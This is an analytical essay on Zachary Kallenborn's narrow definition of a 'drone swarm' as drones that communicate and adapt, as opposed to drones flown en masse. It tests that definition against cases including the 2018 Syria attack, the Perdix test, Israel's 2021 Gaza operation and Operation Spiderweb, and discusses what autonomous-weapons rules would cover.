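# Zachary Kallenborn on which reported drone swarms are true swarms

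## What "drone swarm" means in news reports

A drone is a vehicle with no crew aboard, usually an aircraft, controlled by a remote pilot or its own software. Journalists tend to call many drones flying at once a "drone swarm", whether they are performing a light show or attacking an air base. Engineers and many military writers use the phrase only for a group of drones that act together as a unit. No official definition has resolved this difference. NATO's drone specialists began drafting one but soon ran into difficulty because different communities have different ideas of what a swarm is, according to the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Defining the Swarm* (2022).

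Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and weapons of mass destruction, argues for a narrow sense of "drone swarm". In his Defense One article *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021), he wrote that the term often means only that someone is using several drones at once. By his definition, the drones in a true swarm communicate with one another and change their behaviour as a result. He counts Israel's drones over Gaza in May 2021 as the first such swarm in combat.

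### What steers a drone

A drone follows a pilot's commands, a route loaded before take-off, or a course its software calculates in flight. Many designs combine these methods.

A remote pilot typically steers a drone by radio while watching live video from its camera. The radio link is vulnerable to jamming, which most counter-drone systems use in some form. As Kallenborn explained on the US Army War College's *InfoSwarms* podcast, jamming severs the link between operator and drone, after which the drone may not be able to operate at all.

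A preprogrammed drone does not need a link to a pilot. Before launch, its crew loads a list of waypoints, each a latitude, longitude and altitude, and the drone flies from one to the next by satellite navigation. Jammers can drown out or fake the satellite signal, so designers add inertial sensors, which track the drone's movements and keep it roughly on course when the signal fails. The drone cannot detect that its target has moved.

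Onboard autonomy covers everything a drone's software does without an operator, from avoiding obstacles to recognising targets. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of 1 June 2025 combined it with radio control. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, published that month, 117 small drones took off from trucks parked near Russian air bases, and Ukrainian operators flew them by radio towards long-range bombers. If the signal lagged or dropped out, software trained on images of those bombers took over and steered for the points where a strike would do most damage. The magazine treats this ability to find targets without continuous steering as what makes an attack more than a mass launch. Kallenborn's threshold is communication between the drones, so in his terms a hundred drones that can each recognise a bomber but exchange no information are still a hundred separate weapons.

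His test concerns the radio link between drones, which is separate from the operator's link. The operator's link carries commands from a person to a drone and returns pictures or position reports. An inter-drone link lets the drones share data such as where each one is, what its sensors have picked up, and perhaps which target it has taken. Kallenborn points out in the 2020 monograph that the two links may use different frequencies or entirely different methods, so a jammer that cuts one may leave the other working. A drone can have both links, only one, or neither.

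None of this is visible from the ground, and experts can disagree about a particular display. In the same monograph, Kallenborn cites the light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which about a thousand drones formed moving pictures, as an example of the complex behaviour that connected drones can produce. In *Drone swarms*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Verbruggen (2021) calls the same show a false swarm because each drone flew a programmed pattern and did not interact with the rest. If she is right, the show fails Kallenborn's own test. A precise formation is poor evidence that drones are communicating, since programming can produce it too.

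### Three uses of one word

In everyday use, a "swarm" of drones is a large number of drones close together, however they are organised. Lieutenant Colonel Keirin Joyce, an Australian Army officer with long experience of drone programmes, does not object to the collective noun. But in *Swarm Robotics* (2020), he complains that reporters go from using the noun to implying that the drones behave as a swarm. He noticed the habit growing after 2015, when the chipmaker Intel flew a hundred drones in formation, and he thinks the resulting headlines are both sensational and wrong.

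Military historians and strategists use "swarming" to mean a way of fighting. Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000), in *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, a study for the RAND Corporation, define it as a deliberately structured way to strike from all directions, by "a sustainable pulsing of force and/or fire". They distinguish it from three other forms of battle: the chaotic melee, brute-force massing and nimble manoeuvre. Their examples include the Parthians and the Mongols, whose horse archers could converge on an enemy, and the German U-boat packs of the Second World War. A melee needs the least information, while swarming depends completely on fast and robust communications, because scattered units have to converge at the right moment and then do it again. In these examples people did the communicating, so swarming in this sense does not require robots.

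The remaining use is from robotics, and Kallenborn's definition is of this kind. Here a swarm is a set of machines that interact, pursue a common goal and respond as a group to their surroundings. The idea comes partly from a 1987 paper by the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds, who made simulated birds flock with three rules: stay near the others, do not bump into them, and match their speed. Each bird acts on what it perceives around it, and no leader directs the flock. Joyce considers it essential that members sense their environment and adapt to it independently of a central control unit. Verbruggen puts more weight on interaction between the members.

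A group can be a swarm in one of these senses but not in another. Mongol cavalry swarmed in the tactical sense seven centuries before drones existed. A roboticist would call drones a swarm if they spread over many miles to search for a submarine and shared their findings, although they would be neither densely packed nor attacking anyone. A salvo of one-way attack drones on fixed routes is a swarm only in the everyday sense. On Arquilla and Ronfeldt's scheme it looks more like massing, since a drone that destroys itself on arrival cannot pull back and strike again.

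### The case for the loose use

Still, the public now mostly hears about such salvos, and there is a serious argument for calling them swarms. On 13 June 2025, hours after Israeli air strikes on Iran, Iran launched more than 100 drones at Israel, some 1,700 kilometres away. They included the Shahed-136, a propeller-driven craft 3.5 metres long with a warhead of 40 to 50 kilograms. According to Scientific American, a Shahed costs between $20,000 and $50,000 to build, while a missile of similar range can cost more than $1 million. Iran could therefore send at least a hundred drones for the price of five missiles. Fighter jets, Israel's Iron Dome defences and a US Navy destroyer shot at the drones, and the crews had to sort through a mass of identical moving radar blips.

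Whether the drones communicate with one another hardly matters to the defender, who has to track each one and may need to use an interceptor from a limited stock against it. Analysts call it saturation when more targets arrive than the defence can handle at once or can afford to intercept. CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, a study of Russia's use of the Shahed against Ukraine, notes that Russia often lost more than 75 per cent of its drones and kept launching, because success did not depend on any single drone reaching its target. The drones wore down civilians and used up air defences whose interceptor missiles can cost several hundred thousand dollars each.

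The numbers favour the attacker even when few drones hit their targets. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* puts the price of a Shahed at about $35,000 and the share that hit their targets at under 10 per cent. At a hit rate of 10 per cent, each hit would cost $350,000, about a third of the price of one long-range missile. This comparison is rough because it ignores warhead size and the chance that the missile also fails to arrive. The Center for European Policy Analysis's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West* reports that Russia launched 6,297 long-range attack drones in July 2025 alone, and that Ukraine typically intercepts 80 to 97 per cent. At those rates, between about 190 and 1,260 of that month's drones would have got through.

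Careful analysts also use the word loosely. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* describes Russia as relying on "Shahed swarms" to saturate Ukraine's defences, even though Kallenborn is affiliated with CSIS. CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* uses "swarming methods" to mean overlapping flight paths and staggered waves of launches, which is closer to the tactical use. The loose usage is good enough for someone deciding how many interceptors to buy.

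This use of "swarm" is less helpful to someone who wants to know what the drones will do next. A typical Shahed cannot receive a new course in flight or send anything back, and the drones that flew at Israel could not adjust to events on the way. If defenders shoot down every drone aimed at one airfield, the others fly on to their own targets and the airfield is safe. Drones that shared information might reassign themselves to the airfield. Large numbers of drones can overwhelm defenses without communicating, which Kallenborn does not dispute, but "salvo" or "mass attack" would describe that danger just as well without suggesting an ability the drones lack.

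Russia builds its own version of the Shahed, the Geran, and in the summer of 2025 began fitting it with mesh radios, which let each drone relay signals to its neighbours. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that by early 2026 all series of the Geran carried these radios, and an operator could redirect a drone in flight through a chain of others. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that the Shaheds in a Russian attack cannot change course. But the radios do not by themselves make the drones a swarm in Kallenborn's sense. If the data passing between the drones are a pilot's commands being relayed to another drone, a person is still coordinating them.

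### Thirteen drones in Syria

Others were already having this argument before Kallenborn, in January 2018, after drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. The Russian defence ministry said that ten drones approached the Khmeimim air base and three approached the naval facility at Tartus on the night of 5 January. It said air defences shot down seven and electronic warfare units took control of the other six, of which three landed and three exploded on touching the ground. The ministry reported no casualties or damage.

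Its statement described a "massed" attack and did not use the word "swarm", which the press added. The War Zone (2018), a defence news site, printed the full statement under a headline saying Russia had reported "A Swarm Of Drones", and IBTimes UK followed with *Russia alleges Syrian air base was hit by swarm of drones*. CBS News reported a "mysterious drone swarm". Two weeks later, the Foreign Policy Association's *Swarm drone attack in Syria points to new kind of warfare* (2018) described the incident as apparently the first swarm attack in history. The War Zone was more careful in its article than in its headline. It described the attack as very loosely coordinated and expected a stronger opponent to field something more adaptable and better networked.

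Corrections came quickly. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* compared the drones to wind-up toys loaded with explosives. They had lawnmower engines and bodies held together with tape, followed preset GPS coordinates, and could neither cooperate nor leave their routes. Joyce later wrote that the attack was no more advanced than the German V-1 flying bombs of the Second World War or a salvo of Tomahawk cruise missiles, which nobody had called swarms. In his 2020 monograph, Kallenborn classifies the incident as "drones en masse", his term for many drones that people coordinate, either live or by advance programming, and that do not communicate autonomously with each other.

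Much of the evidence for the fixed routes comes from the Russian ministry, which on 11 January showed maps of flight paths that it said its specialists had downloaded from captured drones. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar*, an investigation of the ministry's statements, found that the briefing offered no concrete evidence for its claims, and questioned the ministry's insistence that the attackers must have had foreign help. Air & Space Magazine concluded that about half the drones got through, which contradicts the ministry's version. But the ministry had little reason to understate the drones' technology. It wanted to show that the attackers had advanced outside support, and drones that coordinated among themselves would have supported that claim much better than thirteen drones flying to fixed coordinates.

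Verbruggen lists several other drone operations that the news called swarms but that were not true swarms. They include a Turkish attack on a Syrian military convoy, in which people controlled each drone remotely, and an Indian military demonstration whose drones did not interact. Tyler Jackson, a US Air Force officer and drone pilot writing for CEPA, finds much of the reporting on Russian swarms in Ukraine misleading for the same reason, because many drones can converge on one target without coordinating the attack among themselves. Joyce in May 2020 and Verbruggen in February 2021 both wrote that no true swarm had yet been used on the battlefield. Kallenborn had also found no case when he wrote his monograph, but an event in May 2021 changed his view.

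## Kallenborn's test: drones that communicate and adapt

Kallenborn's monograph *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, published by the US Air Force's Air University in May 2020, defines a drone swarm as multiple uncrewed platforms or weapons with a shared objective, which "autonomously alter their behavior based on communication with one another". He later applied this definition to Gaza. It requires the drones to change what they do without a person's instruction, and to do so because of something another drone has communicated.

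The definition sets no minimum for "several." Defence and Security, a trade magazine that interviewed Kallenborn around the start of 2022, notes that two drones could technically be a swarm with the right software. The members can be miles apart and can be a mixture of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Size has almost no part in the definition, although it is usually the reason headlines call a group of drones a swarm.

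The requirement of a shared objective excludes drones that only share airspace. Delivery drones from rival firms might communicate and adapt by broadcasting their positions and steering around one another, but each has its own delivery to make.

"Autonomously" describes the change in behaviour, not the whole mission. Kallenborn adds in an endnote that people may keep some control over a swarm, for example by approving each decision to fire, so a swarm need not be an autonomous weapon.

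Most of the groups that fail the test do so because their drones don't communicate with each other. A drone that swerves around a tree has adapted, but it did so independently of the other drones. Kallenborn acknowledges that "swarms" of independent autonomous drones are possible, though he puts the word in quotation marks. He expects that large numbers of drones will need to communicate anyway, if only to avoid accidents.

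The threshold is still low. Two drones that photograph the same field and exchange positions to stay fifty metres apart would meet it. Kallenborn seems content with this. On the US Army War College podcast, he called basic coordination "a pretty simple thing" and said that swarms cover a range of capability above it.

### Ten drones looking for a truck

Suppose ten drones have to find a truck in a square ten kilometres on each side. Each drone starts with a strip one kilometre wide.

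Ten pilots could fly the drones, one each. When the pilot of drone 4 spots the truck, she calls out, and her colleagues turn their drones towards it. The pilots do all the communicating and adapting, so in Kallenborn's terms these are drones en masse.

The same drones could instead fly routes that a planner loaded before take-off. Drone 4 films the truck and carries on to the end of its strip. If drone 7 crashes, no other drone searches its strip. This search would probably look more orderly from the ground than the piloted one, and a journalist might be more inclined to call it a swarm. But it is also drones en masse, because a person coordinated the drones in advance.

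If the drones have radios and software for sharing what they detect, drone 4 can broadcast the truck's position. Drones 3 and 5 then leave their strips to confirm it, and the rest divide up the remaining ground. If drone 7 crashes, drones 6 and 8 each take half of its strip. Engineers call this self-healing. The group is a swarm even if a person launched it, chose the search area and can call it off.

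The drones are harder to classify if they report to a computer on the ground, whose software divides the search again and sends out new routes. No person coordinates them, so they are not quite drones en masse, but they communicate with a hub and not directly with one another. Kallenborn mentions a central hub as one way to collect and distribute a swarm's data, which suggests, but does not establish, that he would count this group as a swarm.

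Alternatively, the drones might have no radios and only watch one another through their cameras. Europhysics News (2026) lists three ways for information to spread in a drone swarm: direct messages, observation of neighbours, and shared maps or traces left in the environment. Observation requires few resources but is ambiguous, since a drone has to infer what its neighbour is doing. Read literally, Kallenborn's test would exclude drones that only watch one another, but many roboticists would include them because Reynolds's simulated birds also only responded to the neighbours they could perceive.

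### Later wordings

Kallenborn has worded his test in different ways. In his 2021 article for Defense One, he wrote that the drones in a true swarm make "collective decisions about where to go and what to do". This is stricter than the 2020 version, since two drones that keep their distance are each adjusting to the other, but it would be a stretch to call that a collective decision. He told Defence and Security that a swarm also incorporates "some form of artificial intelligence and autonomy". He did not present either wording as a change of mind, and by the podcast of June 2022 he was asking only for "some level of communication and coordination".

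Of the definitions Kallenborn calls precise, the loosest is in *A Plague on the Horizon* (2024), his brief for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. The brief defines swarms as "multiple unmanned systems capable of coordinating their actions to accomplish shared objectives". This definition drops communication and the word "autonomously". "Capable of" could also include drones that can coordinate but did not do so on the day.

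That sentence has two notes. One adds that a swarm can consist of thousands of drones. The other cites an article that Kallenborn wrote with Philipp Bleek, a scholar of weapons proliferation. The 2020 monograph took its definition from that article, including the clause about communication. Elsewhere in the brief, Kallenborn writes that drones within a swarm "communicate by definition", and that the system connecting them is what makes them a swarm. The 2024 wording is therefore looser, but the idea behind it has hardly changed.

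The short form was not new either. In a 2020 article for West Point's Modern War Institute that presented the monograph's argument to a wider audience, Kallenborn had defined swarms as multiple drones "collaborating to achieve shared objectives." The abstract of his handbook chapter *Swarming Drones* contains nearly the same phrase.

The short form makes it easier to count a system as a swarm. The 2024 brief gives Red Cat's 4-Ship as an example of a simple commercial swarm. Kallenborn reports that an operator can control six of its drones at once, with four working and two ready to swap in. That describes the link between the operator and the drones, but applying the 2020 test also requires knowing whether the six drones exchange any information with each other.

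### Why separate swarms from drones en masse?

Kallenborn gives three reasons in the monograph: limited human attention, different weaknesses under attack, and technical difficulty. I would not give them equal weight, and the argument about human attention needs the most qualification.

 

A person can attend to only so many drones at once. Kallenborn's figure for this is four, and Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022), in *Swarming Terror*, name its source: Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. That study starts from a simple formula for "fan-out", the number of vehicles one person can handle:

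fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to correct it. If each drone can operate alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of help, the operator can manage four drones, helping one while the other three operate alone.

Cummings and Mitchell argue that this is too generous, because drones also wait for an operator who is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They add the waiting time to the interaction time, so three minutes of waiting in the same example would cut the fan-out from 4 to 2.5. In their simulation, including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation. Even with a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, the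 drop was 36 per cent.

The simulation always used four drones, so it did not test whether an operator could handle a fifth. Any limit comes from the model, which Cummings and Mitchell offer as an upper bound, not an accurate prediction. Earlier simulations had produced figures from one to twelve. *Swarming Terror* describes a pilot "flying" about four drones, but the operators in the study did not steer. Their drones took off with targets and routes already assigned, and the operators monitored them, changed plans and authorised weapons. The underlying ratio has lasted better than the figure of four. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), which describes software that turns one plain-language instruction into a mission for several drones, still treats the ratio as the limit on what an operator can handle.

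The argument has a larger gap, because Kallenborn's category of drones en masse includes preprogrammed drones, which need no attention in flight. One planner can send up a thousand of them, but they can't deal with the unexpected, as when drone 7 crashed and left its strip unsearched. Attention therefore limits only the number of drones that people can control live. A swarm can be both large and flexible.

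The argument about weaknesses is stronger because it follows directly from the definition. If a defender jams the operators' links in the truck search, the ten piloted drones lose their operators' control, the preprogrammed ones are unaffected, and the swarm may keep searching without supervision. Jamming the links between drones affects only the swarm. On the US Army War College podcast, Kallenborn said that without this communication "the notion of a swarm stops being meaningful". By his test, successfully jamming those links turns a swarm back into separate drones in mid-flight. How much harm that does depends on the design, and a swarm that follows one leader may fail differently from one that can send messages along many paths.

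A defender can also attack the rules the drones use to make decisions. Communication makes this worse because it spreads mistakes as well as facts. In the 2024 brief, Kallenborn imagines one drone mistaking a school bus for a tank and others following its lead. A central hub might reduce the drones' dependence on links with each other, but he expects it to reduce their range and slow their response, and it would give the enemy an obvious target.

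Anyone can buy fifty drones, but Kallenborn and colleagues point out that a terrorist cell of a few people does not have enough pilots to fly them all at once. It must either train more pilots or obtain software that lets the drones coordinate, which means combining data from many sensors and writing complex algorithms. When Kallenborn wrote the monograph, he knew of no non-state group with a true swarm. He also could not find commercial software for one, though software for flying many drones at once was increasingly available.

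Kallenborn undercuts this point himself. In the same monograph, he describes the barriers as low, since some of the earliest swarms came from students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in Defense One he warned that if students can make swarms, we can expect them in conflict zones soon. The students designed the Perdix, a small drone that the US military later tested. But the military version was much more than a student project. According to the Department of Defense, scientists and engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory began modifying the drone for military use in 2013, and the best-known test used the sixth generation. Still, swarms become easier to build over time, and by 2024 Kallenborn was writing that turning armed drones into a swarm depends mainly on software that would fit on a thumb drive.

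### Roles inside a swarm

In December 2021, Kallenborn published a typology for the Modern War Institute that sorts the drones in a swarm by the job they do. Attack drones carry weapons or produce other effects, sensor drones gather information, communication drones relay signals, decoys draw fire, and motherships carry other drones. One drone can do several of these jobs. The first four types had already appeared in the monograph under slightly different names.

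The typology doesn't help decide whether a group is a swarm. An air force could launch decoys, sensor drones and attack drones from a mothership on fixed routes, with a relay drone to send images back, but they would be drones en masse if they did not adapt to one another. The Perdix swarm, by contrast, had only one type of drone.

### The light show and the Perdix

Intel (2018) reported using 1,218 drones in its Winter Olympics display, a world record. Peterson (2018), in *PyeongChang*, compared the display to flocking starlings, describing "drone murmurations". Kallenborn offers the show as an example of connected drones in the monograph's main text, but writes in an endnote that the drones did not communicate and so "are not true drone swarms", although they illustrate what swarms could do.

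Kallenborn and Verbruggen therefore agree on the classification, and Kallenborn applies his test correctly, but the show is still a poor example of what communication adds.

The companion article for the Modern War Institute has no such caveat. There Kallenborn cites Intel's progress from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018 as a sign of how easily swarms can grow. But in the monograph he says a swarm's size is limited mainly by its capacity to manage the information passing between drones. Intel's drones passed none, so its record shows that a company can keep 2,018 drones in the air, but not that a swarm that large could manage its communication. If every drone in a group of *n* communicates with every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which means 45 pairs for ten drones, 5,253 for 103, and 741,153 for 1,218. Real networks can broadcast messages or pass them through neighbours, so the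 traffic need not grow this fast, but Europhysics News also warns that direct communication might saturate a network when many drones send at once.

Kallenborn uses a 2012 thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School in the same way. The thesis modelled eight drones attacking a destroyer and found that about four would hit it. In the monograph, he correctly calls this an attack by drones en masse. In the 2024 brief, he uses the same result, alongside Russia's Shaheds, to argue that swarms are a source of cheap mass. These examples show what large numbers of drones can achieve, but not that communication helped. If anything, they support the view that the distinction between a swarm and a mass attack matters little to a defender.

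The Perdix is a much better example. In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 of these drones over China Lake, California. William Roper, who directed the office that ran the test, said in the Department of Defense announcement that they were "not pre-programmed synchronized individuals". He said that each drone communicated with every other, and that the group had no leader and could adjust when drones joined or left. The department also reported collective decision-making, adaptive formations and self-healing. By that account, the Perdix meets all four of Kallenborn's conditions, and he accepted it as a swarm in 2020, 2021 and 2024. But the account is the Pentagon's own, and Verbruggen does not think the developers had achieved a full swarm.

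### How much he claims

Kallenborn wrote in Defense One that people "often" use the phrase "drone swarm" loosely. Five months later, for the Modern War Institute, he wrote that media outlets "often" do this, and he repeated the point on the podcast. He gives no count in any of these places and does not say that most reported swarms are false. Verbruggen writes that "many" of the formations in the news are not swarms, giving examples but no count. To establish whether most reported swarms are false, someone would have to sample news reports and find out how the drones in each one coordinated. Coordination is difficult to determine when the evidence is a video taken from the ground.

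In an October 2024 brief, Kallenborn wrote that only Israel possessed a swarm that had seen actual combat. Russia and Ukraine had then been at war for more than two and a half years and were using drones in enormous numbers. The brief discusses the Shahed attacks and cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month, so he evidently did not think that numbers on this scale made a swarm. He may have written the statement somewhat earlier than October 2024, since an earlier version of the brief had appeared in a collected volume and the latest dated source in its notes is from June 2023.

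## Gaza in 2021, and why a swarm need not be an autonomous weapon

In July 2021, Kallenborn wrote in Defense One that Israel had used "a true drone swarm in combat" during its fighting with Hamas two months earlier, and called it a world first. He repeated that judgement in December for the Modern War Institute, in 2022 on the US Army War College podcast, and in the October 2024 brief. He has consistently said that the swarm was modest and that people still decided what to attack.

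### What the paratroopers did

Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad fired more than 4,000 rockets and mortar shells at Israel in eleven days. They had hidden many of the launchers underground, in places such as schoolyards and gardens, and the Israeli army needed to find them quickly.

On 13 June 2021, Tamir Eshel described the army's answer in Defense Update, a military technology publication. A mortar support company of the Paratroopers Brigade had become a "seek-and-destroy" company with drones from the Israeli arms manufacturer Elbit Systems. Eshel wrote that it had carried out over 30 missions and destroyed dozens of targets several kilometres beyond the border. He dated its first deployment to 6 May, which is probably a mistake because the campaign began on 10 May.

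The closest account to first-hand testimony comes from the company's commander, whom the press could identify only as Major "Mem". He told the Israeli news site Walla that his soldiers had flown more than 30 sorties with the swarms, which "collected precise intelligence and assisted other drones to carry out attacks". Gross (2021) reported the interview in English in *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting*, an article for the Times of Israel. He added that, according to what his newspaper had learned during the fighting, small flocks of quadcopters (four-rotor drones) flew over southern Gaza, and each one watched a specific patch of land. After a launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the place it came from. The military at first kept the operation secret and later allowed the press to publish part of the story.

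Thirty sorties in eleven days is about three a day. Neither Eshel nor Gross gives the number of drones in a flock.

In Defense One, Kallenborn wrote that a small number of Elbit drones "seems" to have coordinated searches, and that the reports did not suggest any particularly sophisticated capability. The drones sent what they found to an app, which combined it with other intelligence. On the podcast, he said the drones were "likely" only doing coordinated searches to help identify a target. In the Modern War Institute article, he wrote that "not much is known about the event". He opened that article by describing Israel as the first military to use a swarm in combat, but ended it by saying, more cautiously, that this "might have been" the first instance.

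Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, had the same reservation. He told Gross that these attacks were a significant milestone, but that it was not clear they were the world's first by a drone swarm. His doubt was about who was first, since another military could have used a swarm without announcing it. He did not dispute that the Israeli drones were a swarm, but this gives Kallenborn only limited support because Inbar uses the word more loosely. He would also count Intel's drone light show over Jerusalem for Israel's Independence Day in 2018. If those drones followed programmed patterns, as Intel's did at the Winter Olympics that year, they fail Kallenborn's test.

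### Did the drones communicate?

The classification depends on whether the drones exchanged information and changed course because of it. Kallenborn wrote for the Modern War Institute that they "communicated and collaborated in making collective decisions", but he gave no technical evidence. In the 2024 brief, he cites only David Hambling's New Scientist article of 30 June 2021 for the Gaza case.

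The most direct published statement is Eshel's in Defense Update, which says the drones operate as a group by "sharing a network", along with autonomous capabilities and artificial intelligence. But he was describing the family of drones in general, and a shared network can also run through a command post. Gross's article has a subheading about small aircraft "all communicating with each other", but nobody he quotes says this about the drones over Gaza. TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat*, a later retelling, attributes the claim to the commander.

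The commander said that the swarms helped other drones to attack. The information about targets probably went through people, because according to Eshel, the soldiers assessed targets at the company's command post. The commander could also have meant that one drone passed a target directly to another, but this is less likely.

A later sale by Elbit gives some indirect support. In March 2022, the company announced that it would supply the British defence ministry with five swarms of six drones each. Janes (2022) quoted its statement that information would be "constantly relayed between the other UAS" (uncrewed aircraft systems) as well as to the ground station. Elbit was therefore offering links between drones less than a year after the fighting, though to a different customer and perhaps in a different system.

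A planner could have assigned the patches before take-off by dividing the area into squares and giving one to each quadcopter, which would then send video back to the company. Gross's description fits this arrangement, which in Kallenborn's terms would be drones en masse.

The Gaza drones may also have been an intermediate case, coordinated by a computer on the ground. Elbit Systems' *Legion-X Operational Capabilities*, a 2022 brochure, describes a kit for searching an area one kilometre square. Eight drones scan the ground in two shifts of four, and two more take turns fixing the position of targets. One person can run the mission from an application that calculates the search pattern, while a base station plans and monitors the flights. The system replaces drones that are low on power. This resembles the version of the truck search in which a computer on the ground redirects the drones,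 and it is unclear whether Kallenborn would call that a swarm. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2022) claims that Legion-X was first used over Gaza in 2021, but Eshel and Gross, who wrote within weeks of the fighting, do not mention it. Eshel names a different Elbit product, the Torch 750 command system, as the backbone of the operation.

Better evidence would be a report that one drone left its area because of a message from another, perhaps to cover for a drone that had gone back to change its battery. The published accounts contain no such report, but this proves little because the army released only some of the details. Kallenborn's threshold is also low enough that even simple coordination would meet it. His classification is therefore reasonable and consistent with these accounts, but the public has to take the communication between the drones largely on trust.

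### How the story grew

Some retellings made the operation sound more advanced than the early accounts did. In United With Israel's *IDF Reveals Ghost Unit Drone Swarms Pinpoint Rocket Launchers in Gaza*, each flock has an area to watch, whereas in Gross's account each drone had its own patch. This small change affects Kallenborn's test because drones that share an area have to divide it somehow, which makes coordination sound more certain. In the same retelling, the army's experimental Ghost Unit operates the drones, but in Gross's account it only developed the concepts that the paratroopers used.

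Other reports said the swarm itself attacked targets. Fox News, citing New Scientist, wrote in July 2021 that Israel had reportedly used a swarm "to locate and attack" Hamas targets. Eshel's article is easy to read the same way, because it credits drone swarms with finding, assessing and striking targets and then checking the damage, although the same sentence places the assessment at the command post. Kallenborn was also imprecise when he wrote for the Modern War Institute that Israel used the swarm "to strike" dozens of targets together with other munitions.

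*Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time*, an entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), adds the most. According to the entry, "fully autonomous" drones operated without human intervention after launch, identified and attacked targets, and killed many militants. The text is labelled "AI generated", and a notice warns readers not to report it as the official view of the OECD or its members.

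Kallenborn had already rejected that version in July 2021, writing in Defense One that, despite some media reports, "there is no indication the swarm made autonomous decisions on who to kill". The early accounts support him. Soldiers assessed the targets, and other weapons carried out the strikes. Eshel explains that the army wanted company commanders to have authority to order and approve attacks themselves.

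In 2022, Kallenborn warned on the podcast that an adversary might falsely accuse a country of using autonomous weapons. The country would struggle to clear itself without revealing its code, which might be classified and which few people could understand. The OECD entry, an automated summary, contains much the same accusation against Israel.

### Coordination and the choice of targets

The mistake is easy to make because "autonomous" can describe two different abilities. Drones may decide among themselves how to divide a search, or they may decide what to attack, and neither ability requires the other. The table separates these abilities and includes the armed, fully autonomous drone swarm (AFADS), Kallenborn's term for a swarm that carries weapons, moves by itself and chooses its own targets. An asterisk marks a placement based on his test rather than his own statement.

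| | People choose the targets, live or in advance | The drones choose the targets |
|---|---|---|
| **The drones coordinate among themselves** | Gaza, May 2021 | AFADS |
| **The drones do not coordinate among themselves** | A preprogrammed salvo\*; Operation Spiderweb under its pilots' control\* | Operation Spiderweb's fallback, if the software picked the aircraft\* |

A preprogrammed salvo, such as a typical Shahed attack before the drones carried mesh radios, belongs at the bottom left because a planner chose every target before launch.

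Operation Spiderweb is harder to classify. Pilots flew its 117 drones remotely, and according to Scientific American, software took over if the signal failed. A person chose the target if the pilot had already lined up on a particular bomber and the software only finished the approach, but the software chose it if it could search a row of parked aircraft and pick any bomber it recognised. In neither case did the drones need to communicate with one another. Spiderweb may therefore have included autonomous weapons, but on this evidence it was not a swarm in Kallenborn's sense, whereas the drones used in Gaza in 2021 were a swarm but not necessarily autonomous weapons.

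Israel has since moved towards arming its swarms. Lappin (2024), in *Israel orders Elbit UAVs for ground forces*, reported contracts worth about $40 million that included reconnaissance drones for "seek and strike swarms". Elbit had also announced a version of its Thor quadcopter that can drop six small bombs. A swarm of such drones would stay at the top left of the table as long as people chose the targets.

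### What a ban would cover

Kallenborn wrote in Defense One that the proposed bans on autonomous weapons would cover autonomous drone swarms, but probably not the swarm that Israel used. He left open whether governments should also ban small, human-controlled swarms, and called that a different issue.

More recent treaty language supports his reading. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as an "integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. The Gaza drones may have identified launch sites, but soldiers assessed the targets before anyone fired.

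Under this wording, unarmed drones and a mortar could together form an "integrated combination", so it would not be enough for Israel to point out that other weapons did the shooting. If software had passed the drones' findings straight to the mortar and fired it, the combination might be an autonomous weapon. The Gaza swarm falls outside the description because a human decision came between the drones' findings and the mortar fire.

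No ban has yet tested this. In November 2026, a review conference of the convention ended without starting treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Kallenborn had predicted in 2021 that the great powers were unlikely to accept a broad ban. He thought narrower limits, such as on swarms designed to attack people, might have more appeal.

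### AFADS as weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn's strongest claim about swarms concerns only AFADS. In the 2020 monograph, he asks why people treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a separate class, and compares swarms with them on the harm they do, the moral objections to them, and their unusual ways of killing, such as disease and radiation. Swarms would kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. But he argues that swarms can grow, and that ten thousand drones with large bombs and missiles would pass virtually any threshold for mass casualties.

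Kallenborn separates AFADS from other swarms on moral grounds. He notes that wind can carry poison gas to people nobody meant to harm, and that a nuclear blast is too large to spare civilians. A swarm whose operators choose the targets can spare them, so he considers it morally no different from other long-range weapons. AFADS depend on software to tell a rifle from a rake, and a farmer who owns a rifle from a soldier. The software would also have to recognise that a wounded soldier may no longer be a lawful target. Kallenborn judged in 2020 that software could not make these distinctions reliably, but he allowed that future technology might.

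The more drones a swarm has, the less able people are to approve each shot, so a swarm large enough to cause mass harm would probably have to choose its own targets. The risk to civilians from a weapon that does this also depends on where an army uses it. South Korea has an automated gun turret in the demilitarised zone that can pick targets, but it cannot move and few civilians go there. If it had wheels, it might follow a target into a civilian area.

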